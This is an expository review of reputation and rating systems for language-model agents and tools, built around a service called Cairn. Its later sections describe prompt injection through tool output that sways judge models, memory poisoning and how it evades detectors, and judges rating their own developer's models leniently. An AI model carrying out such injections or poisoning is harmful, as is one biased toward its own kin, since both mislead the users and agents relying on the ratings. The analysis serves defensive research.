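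Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't work for language-model agents, for two main reasons. First, an agent's record may describe a configuration that no longer exists. They contrast this with aircraft, whose registration numbers stay useful because modifications leave physical traces and require recertification. Second, an agent whose model is fixed can't learn from a bad rating.

The second reason matters less for a system like Cairn, because callers can benefit from reading a unit converter's ratings even if bad ratings don't deter the converter itself. Its operator can also still lose business. Hu and colleagues reply that the responsible operator becomes harder to find as agents delegate to other agents, and that some agents may have no operator. That weakens the deterrent, but callers can still use the ratings as a warning.

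The first reason is stronger, but its importance depends on how often agents change. A record with a three-day half-life mostly describes the current version of an agent that changes every few months, but it is nearly useless for one that changes every few hours. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often deployed agents change.

### Signed definitions and versioned records

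Chard and colleagues point to ETDI, a 2025 proposal for signed tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol. It targets "rug pulls", in which an operator changes a tool after users have come to trust it. If the agent's software keeps the signed definition that the user approved, it can compare that definition with the current one and ask for approval again when they differ. In the example, this would stop the request for passwords before any agent acted on it, without needing any ratings.

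But a signature on the definition doesn't cover the code on the operator's server, so the operator can still change what the converter returns. The operator can also sign a harmful definition, and a user who sees approval requests every week may stop reading them.

Hu and colleagues would go further and tie an agent's record to its whole configuration, so that any change resets its reputation. They point to cryptographic proofs that could confirm a configuration without revealing it. They acknowledge the unsolved problem of how large a change must be to trigger a reset. An agent's memory may change with every task, and if each change counted, the agent would never build a record.

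A milder rule would reduce the weight of old evidence, for example to a tenth, when a new version appears. If the new version of the busy converter then failed on every call, its score would fall below 0.5 after about ten hours and 41 bad calls, instead of three days and 300 bad calls. If the new version worked, the composite would dip only from 0.994 to 0.947. A tool with one rating a day would fall further and drop out of Cairn's recommendations for a day or so after each release.

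The operator of a bad tool could exploit this rule by publishing trivial updates, because cutting all the evidence to a tenth erases as much of a bad record as ten days of fading. Cairn could prevent this by discounting only the good evidence, but that would penalize honest updates. A tool that fails one time in ten would fall from about 0.9 to 0.47 as soon as its maintainer published a new version, even if the update fixed the problem. Maintainers would then have a reason to delay security fixes.

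### Faster penalties

Penalising bad behaviour doesn't require anyone to announce a change. If each bad rating counted ten times, the busy converter would again fall below 0.5 after about 41 bad calls. But an honest tool that fails one time in ten would settle at 0.47, and slanderers could bring a perfect tool down to 0.5 by writing one in eleven of its ratings.

A fixed penalty may not stop a patient cheat. Salehi-Abari and White's *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* simulates a "con-man" that cooperates a set number of times, cheats once and repeats the cycle. It tests con-men against an older trust model in which the penalty for cheating is ten times the reward for cooperating. Those that cooperated 20 or more times between offences still ended up rated as trustworthy.

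Salehi-Abari and White propose that each offence should increase the penalty for the next one and reduce the reward for good behaviour. With their starting values, the first offence halves the trust an agent earns from its next good act. Reliable behaviour gradually restores the reward, but more slowly for agents with more offences. The scheme targets repeated offences because they distinguish a con-man from an operator who made one mistake. However, a small team that releases a new version every week and breaks something in one release out of twenty shows the same pattern of repeated offences as a con-man.

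Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system should immediately cancel its permissions, along with any it has passed on to other agents. They also suggest damping changes in reputation, so that one failure doesn't set off a chain of reassigned tasks. These proposals conflict, because damping slows the drop in reputation that triggers the cancellation.

Penalties could be harsher for deliberate harm than for ordinary failure, since a bug is unlikely to make a unit converter ask for passwords. Raters can still lie about seeing such behavior. But a rater that reports an altered tool definition can attach a copy, and if the operator has to sign its definitions, anyone can check whether the copy is genuine.

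## Do warnings reach the agents that need them?

Even if every rating of the unit converter is honest, an agent may still call it after it has started returning wrong temperatures. If other agents have avoided the converter for a while, their old ratings have faded and nobody has added new ones. A search by task may not bring up the bad reports. An agent that does see a low score may pick the converter anyway, perhaps because it comes first in a list.

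### Avoided tools get no new ratings

In one experiment, Chard and colleagues varied the routing rule, by which simulated agents choose whom to call, and measured how well the system caught liars. Their measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are liars) with recall (the share of liars that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 only if the system flags every liar and nobody else, and it is close to 0 if either share is.

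| Routing rule | Whom an agent calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any peer, whatever its score | 1.00 |
| Trust-weighted | Any peer, with a probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Filter | Only peers with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If every flag was correct, the system caught 89% of liars under trust-weighted routing and about 4% under the filter. With the first two rules, agents keep calling low-rated peers, and those calls produce the ratings that expose them. The filter stops those calls, so the evidence never builds up.

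Liars may have done little harm even when F1 is low, because a liar can't deceive anyone if no agent calls it. Chard and colleagues don't report how many calls failed under each rule, which would show whether the filter protects the agents that use it. The harm falls on agents that don't use the filter, which may look up a liar and find no warning, and on good newcomers, which get no work.

An unrated agent has a confidence of zero, so it fails the filter. With the simulation's k of 5, it needs two full-weight ratings to pass, which it can't get if nobody may call it. If every agent applied the filter strictly from the start, no agent would ever call another. The simulation must get around this, but the paper doesn't explain how.

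Rejection is also permanent for as long as everyone uses the filter. Fading raises a bad score towards 0.5 but never past it, so a good tool that received two bad ratings during a network outage would stay rejected.

Agents could instead avoid only resources with bad records. Suppose they avoid anything that scores below 0.4 under Cairn's live settings. An unrated tool passes, but three ratings of zero are enough to block it, even if they are false. A tool with 20 units of zero ratings becomes eligible again after ten days, when its score has drifted back to 0.4. Chard and colleagues didn't test this kind of rule.

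To keep a warning current for everyone else, some callers must keep trying the broken tool and reporting that it failed. Suppose 11 converters share 100 calls a day, ten always work, one always fails, and every caller rates honestly. If callers choose at random, the broken converter gets nine calls a day and its score settles at about 0.06. If they choose in proportion to score, it gets two calls a day and its score settles at about 0.20.

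### Why agents explore too little

Researchers study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds. On each play, the gambler can explore, by testing a machine to learn its odds, or exploit, by using the machine that looks best so far. In a community of agents, the one that explores risks a poor result while everyone learns from it, so each agent would rather leave exploring to others.

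*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who read all earlier reviews of two products and then buy one. If each customer buys the product with the higher average rating, nearly all of them may end up with the worse one, and the chance of this doesn't shrink as more customers arrive.

Suppose one tool works 90% of the time and another 60%, and agents have tried each of them once. There is a 6% chance that the better tool failed and the worse one worked. Agents that always choose the tool with the higher average will then use the worse tool forever, because the better tool's average is zero and the worse tool's can never fall that low. Fading doesn't solve the problem in Cairn, because it lifts the abandoned tool's score only to 0.5, while a busy tool that works 60% of the time scores about 0.6. For the same reason, agents that always choose the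 highest score would never try a newcomer while the 60% tool was available.

Caution doesn't help either. Banihashem and colleagues show that customers who judge products pessimistically, by the lower part of the plausible range, fail about as often as those who go by the average. Miller's lower-bound rankings are pessimistic in the same way. They suit an agent that must avoid failure, but if everyone used them, the community would seldom discover good new tools.

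Optimists judge a product by the top of its plausible range, so they favour products with few reviews. Even a small share of them helps a lot. Let T be the number of customers, q the share of optimists and η a measure of how wide a range they consider plausible. The total loss from choosing the worse product is then at most of the order of

T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q

where Ω(η) stands for something that grows at least in proportion to η. The first term grows with the number of customers, but it shrinks rapidly as the optimists consider a wider range. The second is a one-off cost of exploring. Halving the share of optimists doubles that cost, but the cost doesn't grow with the size of the community.

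An agent that uses a tool several times has more reason to explore, because it can benefit from what it learns. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models agents that each see the full history, make a fixed number of choices in a row, and plan those choices as well as possible for themselves. However many choices each agent gets, the community can still give up on the better option before discovering that it is better. The paper concludes that someone outside the community has to drive exploration.

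Both models assume that quality never changes. But real tools break and recover, so a community of agents has to keep exploring, which makes the shortage worse. Only a very heavy user gathers enough evidence on its own.

### Who should try doubtful tools?

In one approach from this literature, the platform hides the history and issues recommendations, some of which send people to options that need testing. Cairn's operator can't easily do this because anyone can read the ratings. The other approach is to pay people to explore, which is fairer, but somebody has to fund it.

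A community could also reserve a share of its ordinary calls for doubtful tools. By the earlier arithmetic, a resource needs about 0.3 ratings a day to keep its average confidence at Cairn's recommendation floor. Ten doubtful converters would need three calls a day, or 3% of the traffic in the example. All 218 resources in Cairn's live collection would need about 65 ratings a day. The collection held 933 ratings when the paper appeared, which is about two weeks' worth at that rate.

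Trial calls are realistic because they come from real tasks, but a user shouldn't have a dataset corrupted for the community's benefit. For simple lookups, the agent can send the same request to both the tool on trial and a trusted tool, and use only the trusted tool's answer. This requires an extra call and reveals the request to a second operator. It also doesn't work for actions the agent can't safely do twice, such as sending an email.

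Scheduled tests shift the work of finding faulty tools from users to whoever runs the reputation service. Every three days, a program could ask every converter, including those nobody uses, to convert a few temperatures with known answers. This puts no user's work at risk, and it can show that a repaired tool works again. But a dishonest tool that recognises the tests can answer them correctly and mislead everyone else, so the tests need to look like ordinary calls. They also suit only resources whose correct answers are already known.

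For converters, it is better to test newcomers first and make trial calls only to those that pass. Providers could reasonably pay for the tests, since a good first rating brings them business, as long as they don't choose the questions.

### Finding a warning by searching

An agent that knows a tool's identifier can look up its score directly, but one that knows only its task has to search. Cairn turns the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks resources by how closely the embeddings of their rationales match it.

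Chard and colleagues tested this search on the live collection's 933 ratings of 218 resources. They used the tasks recorded in the ratings as 894 queries and checked whether the search found the resource the agent had used. For each query, they left out the rationale from the rating that supplied it, so a match had to come from an account of another interaction.

| Result | Share of queries |
|---|---|
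| Right resource came first | 36% |
| Right resource in the top five | 65% |
| Top five, with related endpoints grouped together | 84% |
| Top five, resources with mostly negative ratings | 34% |
| Top five, all other resources | 72% |

An endpoint is an address where a service answers a particular kind of request. The increase from 65% to 84% means that in many of the misses, the search found the right service but the wrong endpoint.

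Picking five resources at random would succeed about 2% of the time, so the search works well for its purpose. But the test may overstate how well it works. Raters wrote the task descriptions after using the resource, so they knew more about what to ask for than an agent still looking for a tool, and they may have worded the descriptions much like the rationales.

Bad resources are harder to find because failure reports tend to describe the fault rather than the task. A report such as "timed out after 30 seconds" has little in common with a request to convert temperatures, whereas a success report tends to restate the task, as in "converted 92 K to −181.15 °C correctly". Chard and colleagues confirm that failure reports lie further from task queries than success reports do.

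Chard and colleagues warn that a tool's absence from search results is not evidence that it is safe. If a search leaves out bad tools, an agent that finds the converter elsewhere, such as in a registry, may take its absence from Cairn's results to mean that nobody has complained. The converter may also be missing because nobody has rated it, because its ratings have faded, or because the complaints don't mention temperatures.

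An agent can avoid this problem by looking up the exact resource before calling it, however it found it. A direct lookup returns the score even when confidence is low, and a fresh one also avoids relying on cached scores. Cairn's operator could also improve the search by matching the new task against the task descriptions that many ratings include, instead of only against rationales. A report of a timeout would then be as easy to find as a report of success, but the paper doesn't test this.

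### Do agents act on ratings?

The best measurements of how agents use ratings come from shopping experiments. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one of eight products shown in a grid of two rows and four columns. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages with random changes to position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then estimated how much each change affected the choice.

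The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for reviews, price and position follow from the paper's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
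| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

So agents respond quite strongly to ratings, but for Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product up one row had as much effect as adding a quarter of a star. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher and the products were otherwise identical, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%. They made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

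Agents usually choose tools from text rather than from a picture of a shop, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list of product data. The effects of position and badges remained, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

Agents' strong response to small differences could cause trouble with Cairn's scores. A tool with 20 perfect ratings gets a score of 0.895 and a tool with 30 gets 0.926, though neither has failed. An agent that treated this gap as a difference in quality would be reacting to popularity. It is unknown whether agents would respond to Cairn's scores as they do to stars.

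### Familiar names

A source's well-known name can influence an agent's choice more than its content does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B, from six developers. In one test, the models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the publishers' names between articles noticeably changed their choices. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

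Ratings mattered more when the sellers' names were unfamiliar. Khan and colleagues also had models choose among little-known Amazon sellers of the same product. GPT-4.1-Nano tended to favour highly rated sellers. It also responded to instructions, picking the cheapest seller in 48.4% of cases by default and in 70% when told to focus on price.

Most community tools are more like the unknown sellers than the newspapers, so their ratings should have some influence. The risk is greater when a low-rated tool has a famous name, or a similar one, because an agent might trust the name over the tool's record, though Khan and colleagues didn't test this with tools.

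### Sales language in tool listings

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tools. In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini received a request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Wang varied the text of one listing and ran every trial with the listings in both orders. Adding four kinds of empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-mini chose that tool from 47% to 90%. For GPT-5.4-nano, the share rose from 53% to 96%. Adding a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a forecast, had about the same effect as adding one superlative.

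When the two listings were identical, each model picked the first listing about 86% of the time. In a separate, exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second.

Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but it did make numerical limits easier to miss. In one task, the agent had to email 120 subscribers, and the praised tool allowed three recipients per message. Across four such tasks, GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with it.

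In exploratory experiments, Wang also compared a tool described with sales copy to the same tool described neutrally, then added a three-star "commercial partner" rating to the version with sales copy. The table shows how often each model chose that version.

| Model | No rating | Three-star rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 72% |
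| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 48% |

The mediocre rating made the sales copy less effective on every model, but four of the five still chose that tool more than half the time. The words "commercial partner" may also have made the models less likely to choose it, so the drop can't be attributed to the rating alone. The figures cover only three of the experiment's five kinds of task, and Wang had chosen all five because sales copy had worked well on them before. A general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6.

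Some sales language imitates reputation. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of products with the same price and star rating and added one sentence to one of them. They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so the model considered whether the claim was relevant.

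These prices vary widely between models, partly because some models are much less sensitive to price than others. They don't apply to free tools, and the experiment didn't test popularity claims against poor ratings. The experiment does show that an operator can gain an advantage by writing one sentence about its popularity, while building a real record takes many independent ratings.

None of these studies tested a current flagship model, and none put a score and confidence level like Cairn's beside a tool listing. Model updates can also change the biases. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

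In Wang's tests, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on numerical limits rose from 49% to 88% when a registry-style format listed each tool's limits in separate fields and removed the sales text. To warn agents, a registry could show community scores in the same format and shuffle the order of tools.

For serious warnings, it would be safer to have the software around the model block tools with bad records than to depend on the model's judgement. The software could look up each tool before a call and apply the block regardless of the tool's listing. Somebody would still have to test the blocked tools to see whether they had recovered.

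## Can language models be trusted to write the ratings?

Blocking a tool because of its record makes sense only if the record is accurate. In a community of agents, language models write much of that record. They can misread a result, repeat each other's mistakes, or be misled by text that somebody wrote to influence them.

### From tool call to rating

Cairn's add-on for Claude Code uses a hook, which is code that the agent's software runs after each tool call, including web searches and MCP calls. The hook passes the call and an excerpt of the result to a small judge model, which applies the rubric and returns a rating in a fixed format. A sanitizer program validates the rating, and the add-on then sends it to Cairn in a batch. Users can choose how often their agent reports.

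Chard and colleagues don't list what the sanitizer checks. A sanitizer can easily reject an out-of-range score such as 1.7 or a missing field, but it can't determine whether a tool deserved its 0.9.

The judge often can't tell whether a result is correct either. It can redo the calculation if the unit converter returns −181.15 °C for 92 K, but it can't check a critical temperature from a materials database unless it already knows the right value. An excerpt of a silently truncated result may look just like an excerpt of a complete one. The hook also runs straight after the call, so the judge rates the result before the agent has used it. If the agent discovers a day later that the data were wrong, it has to submit another rating itself.

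### Fifteen thousand ratings on Moltbook

Chard and colleagues tested model-written ratings on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents. They had a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, which produced 14,966 ratings. Of these agents, 73% averaged above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. The judge also flagged 18 attempted prompt injections, about one in 830 comments, and rated them 0.0.

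Most of the low-rated agents were poor commenters rather than attackers. They averaged 0.73 for good faith and 0.61 for staying on topic, but only 0.23 for reasoning. The most common problems the judge flagged were low effort and self-promotion.

An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma, the platform's own score (0.02). Median karma was 117 in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated one. Chard and colleagues conclude that the judge detects differences in trustworthiness that popularity doesn't reflect. But random ratings would also produce correlations near zero.

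Claude Sonnet, used as a second judge, re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its scores correlated strongly with Gemma's (r = 0.85). The two agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments, but near the middle of the scale they differed by 0.23 on average. A comment that one judge rated 0.5 could easily get 0.27 or 0.73 from the other, which would put it in the low-rated or the high-rated group.

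This agreement shows that the rubric produces fairly repeatable scores, but not that the scores are accurate. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, such as confusing fluent writing with sound reasoning. The study had no independent ground truth, such as verdicts from human experts or a record of which agents later deceived someone. The wide spread of scores isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a judge can spread its scores widely and still give the lowest scores to the wrong agents.

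Judging comments is also easier than judging tools, because a comment and the discussion around it usually contain everything needed to rate its reasoning, while the fault in a database may be a missing record. A better test for Cairn would give the judge tool calls with known faults and count how many it caught. The 91 silent failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed in scientific databases would be a good place to start.

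### The cost of honest mistakes

The earlier formula for the share of false zeros that a tool can survive, 1 − p/a, also gives the cost of honest mistakes. Here p is the pass mark and a is the average that honest raters would give. If they wrongly give a perfect converter zero with probability e, then a is 1 − e, and with a pass mark of 0.5 the tolerable share of liars is

1 − 1/(2(1 − e)).

If honest raters are wrong 20% of the time, the tolerable share of liars falls from 50% to 37.5%. The table also shows how a stricter pass mark of 0.65 affects a heavily rated tool.

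| Honest raters' error rate (e) | Tolerable share of liars, pass mark 0.5 | Tolerable share of liars, pass mark 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 44% | 28% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 19% |
| 30% | 29% | 7% |
| 40% | 17% | Fails without any liars |

The same formula covers the opposite mistake, in which honest raters miss the fault in a broken tool with probability e. If the operator's friends always give the tool 1.0, it reaches 0.5 at the same share of liars.

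Raters probably miss faults more often than they invent them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents adopted 35.5% of the plausible errors in code execution and 68.0% of those in web search. If raters missed faults at the first rate, liars would need 22% of the ratings to raise a broken tool's score to 0.5. At the second rate, the tool would score above 0.5 without any liars. A separate judge might do better because its only job is to assess the result, or worse because it is a small model that sees only an excerpt. Chard and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate.

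### Many raters, few opinions

These calculations treat mistakes as independent. But raters that run on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake about the same tool, which changes who the mistakes harm.

Suppose a large number of perfect tools each have 20 full-weight ratings, and each rating has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a typical tool averages 0.8 and gets a composite of 0.737, and fewer than one tool in a thousand falls below 0.5. If all the raters instead use one model that always misjudges the same fifth of the tools, four fifths of the tools score 0.895 and the rest score 0.105. The average composite is still 0.737, but one perfect tool in five now gets a very low score, and Cairn reports a confidence of 0.87 in that score. Further ratings from the same model would only raise the confidence.

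Real models fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how much independent evidence a group of judges provides with a formula from survey sampling. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges there are, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to judges that picked the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100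 people.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent judges' worth | Ceiling for any number of similar judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (same study) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Nine judges from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar (0.60). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same on a far larger scale. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Models from the same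 company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher figures for forecasting, with error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events that had since been decided. This measure overstates how alike the models are, though. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared mistake. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

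Kohli's results show that agreement among judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

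Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes, including weighting judges by their accuracy. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat the whole panel. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

If errors in Cairn's ratings had a correlation of 0.39, 20 ratings would count as 2.4 independent ones, and their confidence would fall from 0.87 to 0.44. This is only a rough guide, because the judges in these studies all assessed the same item. Agents that rate a converter have each made a different call, which should make their mistakes less alike. But agents that all use the same judge model should make more similar mistakes than agents using judges from different developers. Hossain and colleagues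 found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Better judges are still worth using, even if their mistakes are less independent. On general answer quality, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. The ten open-weight judges averaged 63%, and their majority vote scored 60%. But on a set of safety questions, the three strong models averaged 71%, and their majority vote scored only 68%. Adding weaker models raised the majority vote to 71%, because the weaker models tended to make different mistakes from the strong ones.

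A reputation service could record which model wrote each rating and limit how much weight any one model carries, as it might cap an owner's accounts. The rating fields that Chard and colleagues describe don't include the judge's model. A cap would still be imperfect, since different models also share errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted answers to find their shared mistakes. For tools, those answers could come from the same unannounced tests that help expose liars.

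Shared errors can also inflate ratings when agents rate other agents. Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, and each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Judges marked some wrong answers as correct because they made the same mistakes themselves. Agents built on one company's models might therefore give each other good ratings without colluding.

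### The rated tool supplies the evidence

A judge model has to read the tool's output, which the tool's operator controls. Chard and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite research in which short phrases embedded in a text swayed the judge. If many raters use the same judge model, text that sways one will probably sway the others.

Cairn's rule is that content gets 0.0 if it tries to instruct the agent. This gives operators a reason not to try, and the zero given to a clumsy attempt warns everyone else. But the judge has to enforce the rule, and a judge that falls for an attempt won't apply it. Gemma flagged 18 attempts on Moltbook, and nobody knows how many it missed.

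The rule can also give harmless resources a zero. A preprint aggregator could get one because of a single abstract that a stranger wrote, and a security guide could get one for quoting an example of an attack. Skills are even harder to rate because they consist of instructions to the agent. The judge has to decide whether those instructions serve the user, which is harder than detecting them.

Software can measure some parts of a rating without a language model, such as how long a call took, how many tokens it used and whether it returned an error. The wording of the result can't change these measurements. A service that kept them separate from the model's opinions would let agents see when the two disagree. This wouldn't help with accuracy, where the model's judgment is most needed and easiest to manipulate.

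### From a rationale into an agent's memory

Other agents will read the rationale a judge writes. Cairn's formulas limit how much one rating can change a score, but there is no comparable limit on how a rationale can influence an agent that reads it. An agent that searches by task gets the matching rationales along with the ranking, and a hostile rater may have written one of them. An honest judge could also pass on an attack by quoting it as evidence.

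The danger lasts longer if an agent saves what it reads. Researchers call it memory poisoning when harmful content gets into an agent's long-term memory and influences the agent in later sessions, after the original source is gone. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure this, but only for agents with their own separate memories.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 test cases run on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. The tests checked whether harmful content from an outside source, such as a document or web page, reached the agent's memory, and whether stored content then affected a later session.

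| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content reached memory | 34% | 67% |
| Stored content affected a later session | 17% | 65% |

Both systems ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120B, so the difference doesn't come from the model. Hermes saves more of what it reads than OpenClaw does, and it loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. This makes Hermes better at remembering useful things but also easier to poison.

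*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems while keeping the rest of the agent's setup largely the same. Each of its 155 task sequences ran over several sessions, with harmful content appearing once. With basic attacks on tasks of a single kind, the content influenced later behaviour in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the system. With attacks tuned to each system, it did so in 30% to 71%. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the harmful content had to compete with them and had less effect, but it still affected later tasks in four of the five systems. The study did not test any defences.

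Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best caught 67.67% of the harmful content while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless content, and adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve it. It caught 84% of the content that had recognisable warning signs but only 43% of the content that looked like ordinary information. A false rationale will often look like ordinary information. For example, "This converter is the standard choice for cryogenic data" contains no suspicious wording, and whether it is harmful depends on whether it is true.

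Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that no inspection of the content can solve this problem. Louck compared several kinds of defence on eight models by counting how often stored text led an agent to take a harmful action, such as making a payment or disclosing data. A defence that scored the content stopped every attack in its original form. Once the text no longer showed its untrusted origin, 68% of attacks succeeded, as many as with no defence. In a smaller test, Louck varied how suspicious an item had to look before a model blocked it. The setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions let 25.9% of attacks through.

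Louck's own defence records where each item came from and ignores its content. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. Untrusted information can't trigger a payment or similar action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the details or the user approves. No attack succeeded against this defence, and it allowed every legitimate action that had confirmation. Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, but the defence also stopped four attacks taken from other researchers' work. Its guarantee depends on the software labelling every source correctly.

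By this standard, a Cairn rationale is untrusted text from a stranger, and agreement among 20 strangers doesn't amount to two trusted sources. An agent could read rationales for information but never pay, delete or send anything on their authority. This defence doesn't prevent untrusted text from biasing an agent's answers, so a misleading rationale can still lead an agent to rely on a bad converter.

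None of the three benchmarks covers a memory shared by agents with different owners, and Dash and colleagues and Louck explicitly exclude it. In the benchmarks, the attacker first has to get an agent to save the content, which failed about two times in three with OpenClaw. A community store such as Cairn is easier to write to in this respect, because anyone with a key can submit a rationale directly.

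### Checked citations and a permanent log

Once a resource has at least three ratings, Cairn has a model summarize them. Each highlight must cite the identifiers of real ratings. Software checks the identifiers, and Cairn rejects the summary if any are invented.

This check stops the model from making up a source and lets readers check the originals. But a real identifier doesn't prove that the cited rating supports the highlight, or that the rating is true. Chard and colleagues don't say that the three ratings must come from different raters, so one party might supply all of them. A summary can also make a stranger's claim look more authoritative, because readers see it in the service's words instead of the rater's. An agent that reads only the summary would need to trust it no more than the least trustworthy rationale behind it.

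The append-only log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a judge model is found to have misjudged every database for a month, the operator can replay the log without that model's ratings, provided the operator knows which ones it wrote. Replaying the log can't undo decisions that agents have already made, or remove a rationale that they have copied into their own memories.

A log also doesn't prevent an attack. Louck's defence includes a tamper-evident log, but when Louck switched it off, neither the success of attacks nor the agents' usefulness changed. Keeping everything could prolong the harm in Cairn, because agents can still retrieve a rationale after its rating has faded. Chard and colleagues don't describe a way to hide or withdraw a harmful rationale.

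### What a rationale gives away

Automatic rating makes the privacy problem worse, because the judge sees the user's data. A tool call contains whatever the agent sent, which might be a file name, a customer's address or a question about an illness, and the result may contain more. A good rationale is specific, which encourages the judge to repeat these details. Suppose an agent uses a converter on the critical temperature of an unpublished compound. The review "Correctly converted 92 K for the new nickelate sample" would be helpful, but it would also reveal the laboratory's finding to competitors.

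Cairn's ratings are public, and Cairn may publish a rationale that the user hasn't seen. Chard and colleagues describe a sanitizer that validates the rating, but they don't say that it checks for names or confidential data, and they describe no other step that removes private details. If the judge model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the excerpt, even if the rating doesn't mention it.

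The permanent log makes mistakes hard to correct. A laboratory that notices the leak a week later would want Cairn to delete the text, but an append-only log is designed to keep every entry. An operator could store the rationales separately from the scores and erase a text without affecting the scores, but copies that other agents had already saved would remain.

Removing the details before the rating leaves the user's machine would be safer. The add-on could send the score, the measured values and a failure type from a fixed list automatically, and ask the user before sending any free text. A fixed list can't carry a compound's name or instructions to other agents. Readers would learn that the converter had returned a wrong value, but not that the fault affected only temperatures below 100 K.
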